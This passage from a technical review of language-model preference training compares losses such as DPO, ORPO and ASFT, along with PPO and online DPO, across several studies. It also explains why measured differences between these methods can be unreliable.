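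## How much the loss matters next to the rest of the training recipe

In the GAW-PO experiments, a low β and a weaker rejected term raised the scores more than the choice of tokens did. Papers that introduce a loss seldom allow this kind of comparison, because the new method and its baseline usually differ in several ways at once. Studies that change only one part of the recipe show more clearly how much the loss matters.

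### Eight losses with the same recipe

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight losses on fixed preference pairs. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) separately push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down, although Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term. The score is usually the log-ratio of policy to reference, but ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the response's length-corrected probability.

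ORPO and ASFT normally train a base model in one stage, with a supervised term in the loss and no β. The researchers moved the supervised training into a separate first stage and added a β to both losses. In the main comparison, all runs on a given model started from the same supervised checkpoint and used the same pairs. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss, in most cases with three or four learning rates. The whole project took 651 GPU-days.

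Moving supervised training out of ORPO's loss and into a separate first stage raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent. This was about level with DPO, which reached 23.4 per cent.

The next table gives the main results, with each loss at its best settings. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates, the summaries were compared with human-approved ones, and the mathematics column shows average accuracy across six tests.

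| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 91.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 91.4 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 91.6 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 90.2 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 92.6 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 91.8 | 30.8 |
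| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 87.2 | 30.8 |

Every loss at least doubled the supervised model's AlpacaEval score. On the 8B model, the pairwise losses beat the pointwise ones by 5.1 points on average, and every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B. The gap was only 0.5 points on the 3B model and 1.5 points in mathematics. The best and worst of the four pairwise losses on the 8B model were 1.4 points apart, and each score had a standard error of about 0.8, so none was clearly best. These similar results are less surprising because losses with quite different derivations can be equivalent, as *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) points out.

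The 5-point gap may partly reflect the range of learning rates tested. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. A wider range could therefore have improved either group.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how each loss responds when both scores move together. For ASFT, raising both scores equally by a small amount changes the loss at a rate of $\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$. With scores of 2 and 1, this is 0.88 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.61. Training pushes the preferred score up with a strength of 0.12 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.73, so the net pressure is to lower their average even though their order is already correct. A pairwise loss pushes the two scores equally hard in opposite directions, so it puts no pressure on the average. They argue that pointwise training wastes some of the model's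 capacity on shifting the average. If so, pairwise losses benefit from not constraining absolute probability, even though this also permits likelihood displacement.

In tests on tiny artificial networks, pointwise losses did worse at ranking when the network had three hidden units, but the gap disappeared in networks with more than four. The results for language models were similar, with the largest gap on tasks of medium difficulty. However, the study had no independent measure of difficulty, so the explanation is hard to test on new tasks.

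### Supervised training and low-rank updates

Doing some supervised training before preference training matters more than how much is done. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount and found that about 10 per cent of the UltraChat dataset, or 21,000 conversations, was enough to reach at least 95 per cent of the final score.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compared the effect of adding DPO with that of updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. The model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its main task was to decide whether two questions had the same meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

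| Weights updated | Supervised training | Supervised training, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.87 | 90.05 |
| LoRA only | 87.70 | 88.48 |

Full fine-tuning added 1.6 to 2.2 points, and DPO added 0.2 to 0.8. Training on 283,000 examples instead of 2,830 raised accuracy by 10 points, although the number of passes over the data also changed.

DPO without any supervised training reached 89.46 per cent, but this is weak evidence of how DPO performs on ordinary text. With only two possible answers, the supervised loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference model, so it becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, which differs from the supervised loss only by the factor $\beta$.

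They ran each setting once and reported the best checkpoint's score on the same data they used to choose it, so a difference of 0.2 points is not reliable. The LoRA result also may not carry over to larger models. In Qu and colleagues' supervised runs on Llama 2-7B, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when both used Adam, but better when both used Muon.

### Preference data, algorithm and reward model

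The broadest comparison of this kind is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which started from Tülu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. It ranked preference data as the most important component, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for reinforcement learning.

After DPO on each of 14 datasets, the model's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Dataset size did not determine the ranking, since HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, scored 58.0 and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, scored 58.1. Training on the worst dataset, from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best result came from UltraFeedback, with labels based on separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness.

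Huang and Goyal found a possible reason why data has such a strong effect. They listed the features that distinguished preferred from rejected responses, and those that distinguished a model's answers after training from its answers before. The two distributions of features were similar, so the model had picked up features roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the pairs, whether or not they were relevant to quality.

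Changing the algorithm had a smaller effect. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average). PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

A larger reward model helped much more in best-of-N selection than in training. With 16 samples per prompt, moving from a 13B to a 70B reward model increased the selection gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points. In PPO, the same change raised the overall average by only 0.6, mostly through a 5-point gain on grade-school mathematics. Prompts from the target task mattered in one case, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46 to 62 per cent with a 70B reward model and prompts from that benchmark's training set.

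These sizes were measured on models and datasets from 2024, but later work supports the emphasis on data. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, improving only the preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 10.7 points, about twice the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. In a survey, Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that progress now depends more on coordinating the stages of training than on any single objective, though they did not measure this.

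### Why online training can beat DPO on the same labels

PPO's advantage over DPO is puzzling when both use the same preference labels. PPO's reward model learns only from those labels, and the responses the policy generates add no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

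To test this in practice, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters throughout. Offline DPO used the human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same human labels ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Over three seeds, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

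They considered six explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | The reward model's labels add no new human information |
| DPO keeps the policy less close to the reference model | The gap remained with the same regularisation in both methods |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO brought almost no gain |
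| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still helped when all the labelled pairs came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to new responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar data, which itself needs explaining |
| A good reward is simpler to learn than a good policy | The gap almost vanished on tasks designed to remove this difference |

Swamy and colleagues favour the last explanation. Recognising a good summary may be much easier than writing one, so a limited number of labels can train a reward model better than they can train a policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that does well under this simple reward. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

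If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging a response is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, online DPO added at most about 1 point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L is no easier than writing, because it requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

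The results of both tests have other possible explanations. Two-word answers leave less room for any method to improve, and a reward model that failed to learn ROUGE-L would also bring no gain. The evidence against the first explanation is also weak. The policy's own samples can be useful without new human judgements, because they let training apply what the reward model has learned to mistakes the policy actually makes.

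### When DPO does as well or better

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs better when the data are unlimited but the models may be unable to represent the right answer.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO equal or better |
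| Policy cannot | RLHF equal or better | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. If only the policy is too limited, online DPO can still perform worse than RLHF, even with a carefully chosen sampler.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large tested these predictions by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was half-frozen, while online DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was unrestricted. A reward model that is too small or poorly trained can therefore reverse the usual result.

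RLHF also has an advantage when labels are limited, because a DPO policy has to learn the value of each partial response, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. For a task with two-token responses where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, Shi and colleagues prove that the reward model's error with $n$ pairs can shrink as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 5 per cent of 4,096 features affect the reward, these are about 1,700/$n$ and 4,096/$n$, so DPO needs roughly 2.4 times as many pairs, ignoring constants.

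The better rate requires an estimator that may be impractical to compute. The guarantee for a practical one is only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is about 0.41 for 10,000 pairs, the same as DPO's $d/n$. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an ordinary reward model still outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. Swamy and colleagues also expect the gap to close with enough labels, but it stayed roughly constant at every dataset size they tried.

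### Why the measured differences are unreliable

**Unequal tuning** of two losses can create a larger difference between them than any found in the comparison of eight losses. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2 per cent. If β had been left at 1, ASFT would have appeared 47 points worse than DPO instead of 4.

Trying more settings also gives a method more chances of a lucky score. If runs of equal true quality varied independently by 0.8 points, the best of 7 would score about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of 36 about 1.7. On Llama 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 7 settings for SimPO and 36 for NCA. The larger number of settings would have favoured NCA, so it cannot explain SimPO's lead.

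The amount of usable data can also differ between losses. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) warns that its results do not compare the losses at equal sample counts. KTO could use all 1,871 labelled responses, but DPO, ORPO and SimPO needed a good and a bad response to the same prompt, which left 742 pairs.

Judges that favour longer responses can change which method ranks higher. In the tests of the separate supervised stage, ORPO scored 24.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 23.4 with the length correction, but without it ORPO scored 17.8 and DPO 20.0. The choice of benchmark also affects the size of the gap. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, PPO's average lead over DPO was 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 0.7 across the whole set of benchmarks.

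Comparing methods at a single decoding temperature can favour one of them, as the comparisons of DPO and PPO at several temperatures showed. Changing the temperature can also affect the results more than the method being studied does. When Feng and Yang had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 improved the similarity score by 0.57, while DPO improved it by at most 0.28.

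Small differences between methods are hard to trust when each method is trained with **few random seeds**. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.8 points. Reducing it to 0.5 would take eight runs per method. Single runs can be especially misleading. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO, the average score fell by 0.4 points for their Llama 2 model and by 6.9 for their Llama 3 model. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether Llama 3 responds differently to the added prompts or one run went wrong.

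The effects in the final table are in points on each study's own measure, so their sizes are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Component varied | Held fixed | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Pairwise or pointwise loss | Llama 8B, supervised stage, pairs | 5.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Choice among four pairwise losses | Same | 1.4 between best and worst |
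| Gorbatovski and colleagues | β in ASFT | Llama 3B, loss, summarisation data | 43.4 |
| Feng and Yang | DPO after supervised training | GPT-2, task, weights updated | 0.2 (all weights), 0.8 (LoRA) |
| Feng and Yang | All weights or LoRA | GPT-2, task, training stages | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Preference dataset | Tülu 2 13B, DPO | 9.5 between best and worst |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO or DPO | Tülu 2 13B, labelled data | 0.7 on average |
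| Ivison and colleagues | 13B or 70B reward model | Tülu 2 13B, PPO, UltraFeedback | 0.6 |
| Swamy and colleagues | Online or offline pairs | Human labels, DPO loss, hyperparameters | 10 to 12; about 1 for two-word summaries |
| Shi and colleagues | Capacity of policy and reward model | GPT-2 Large, prompts, true reward | Changes which method wins |
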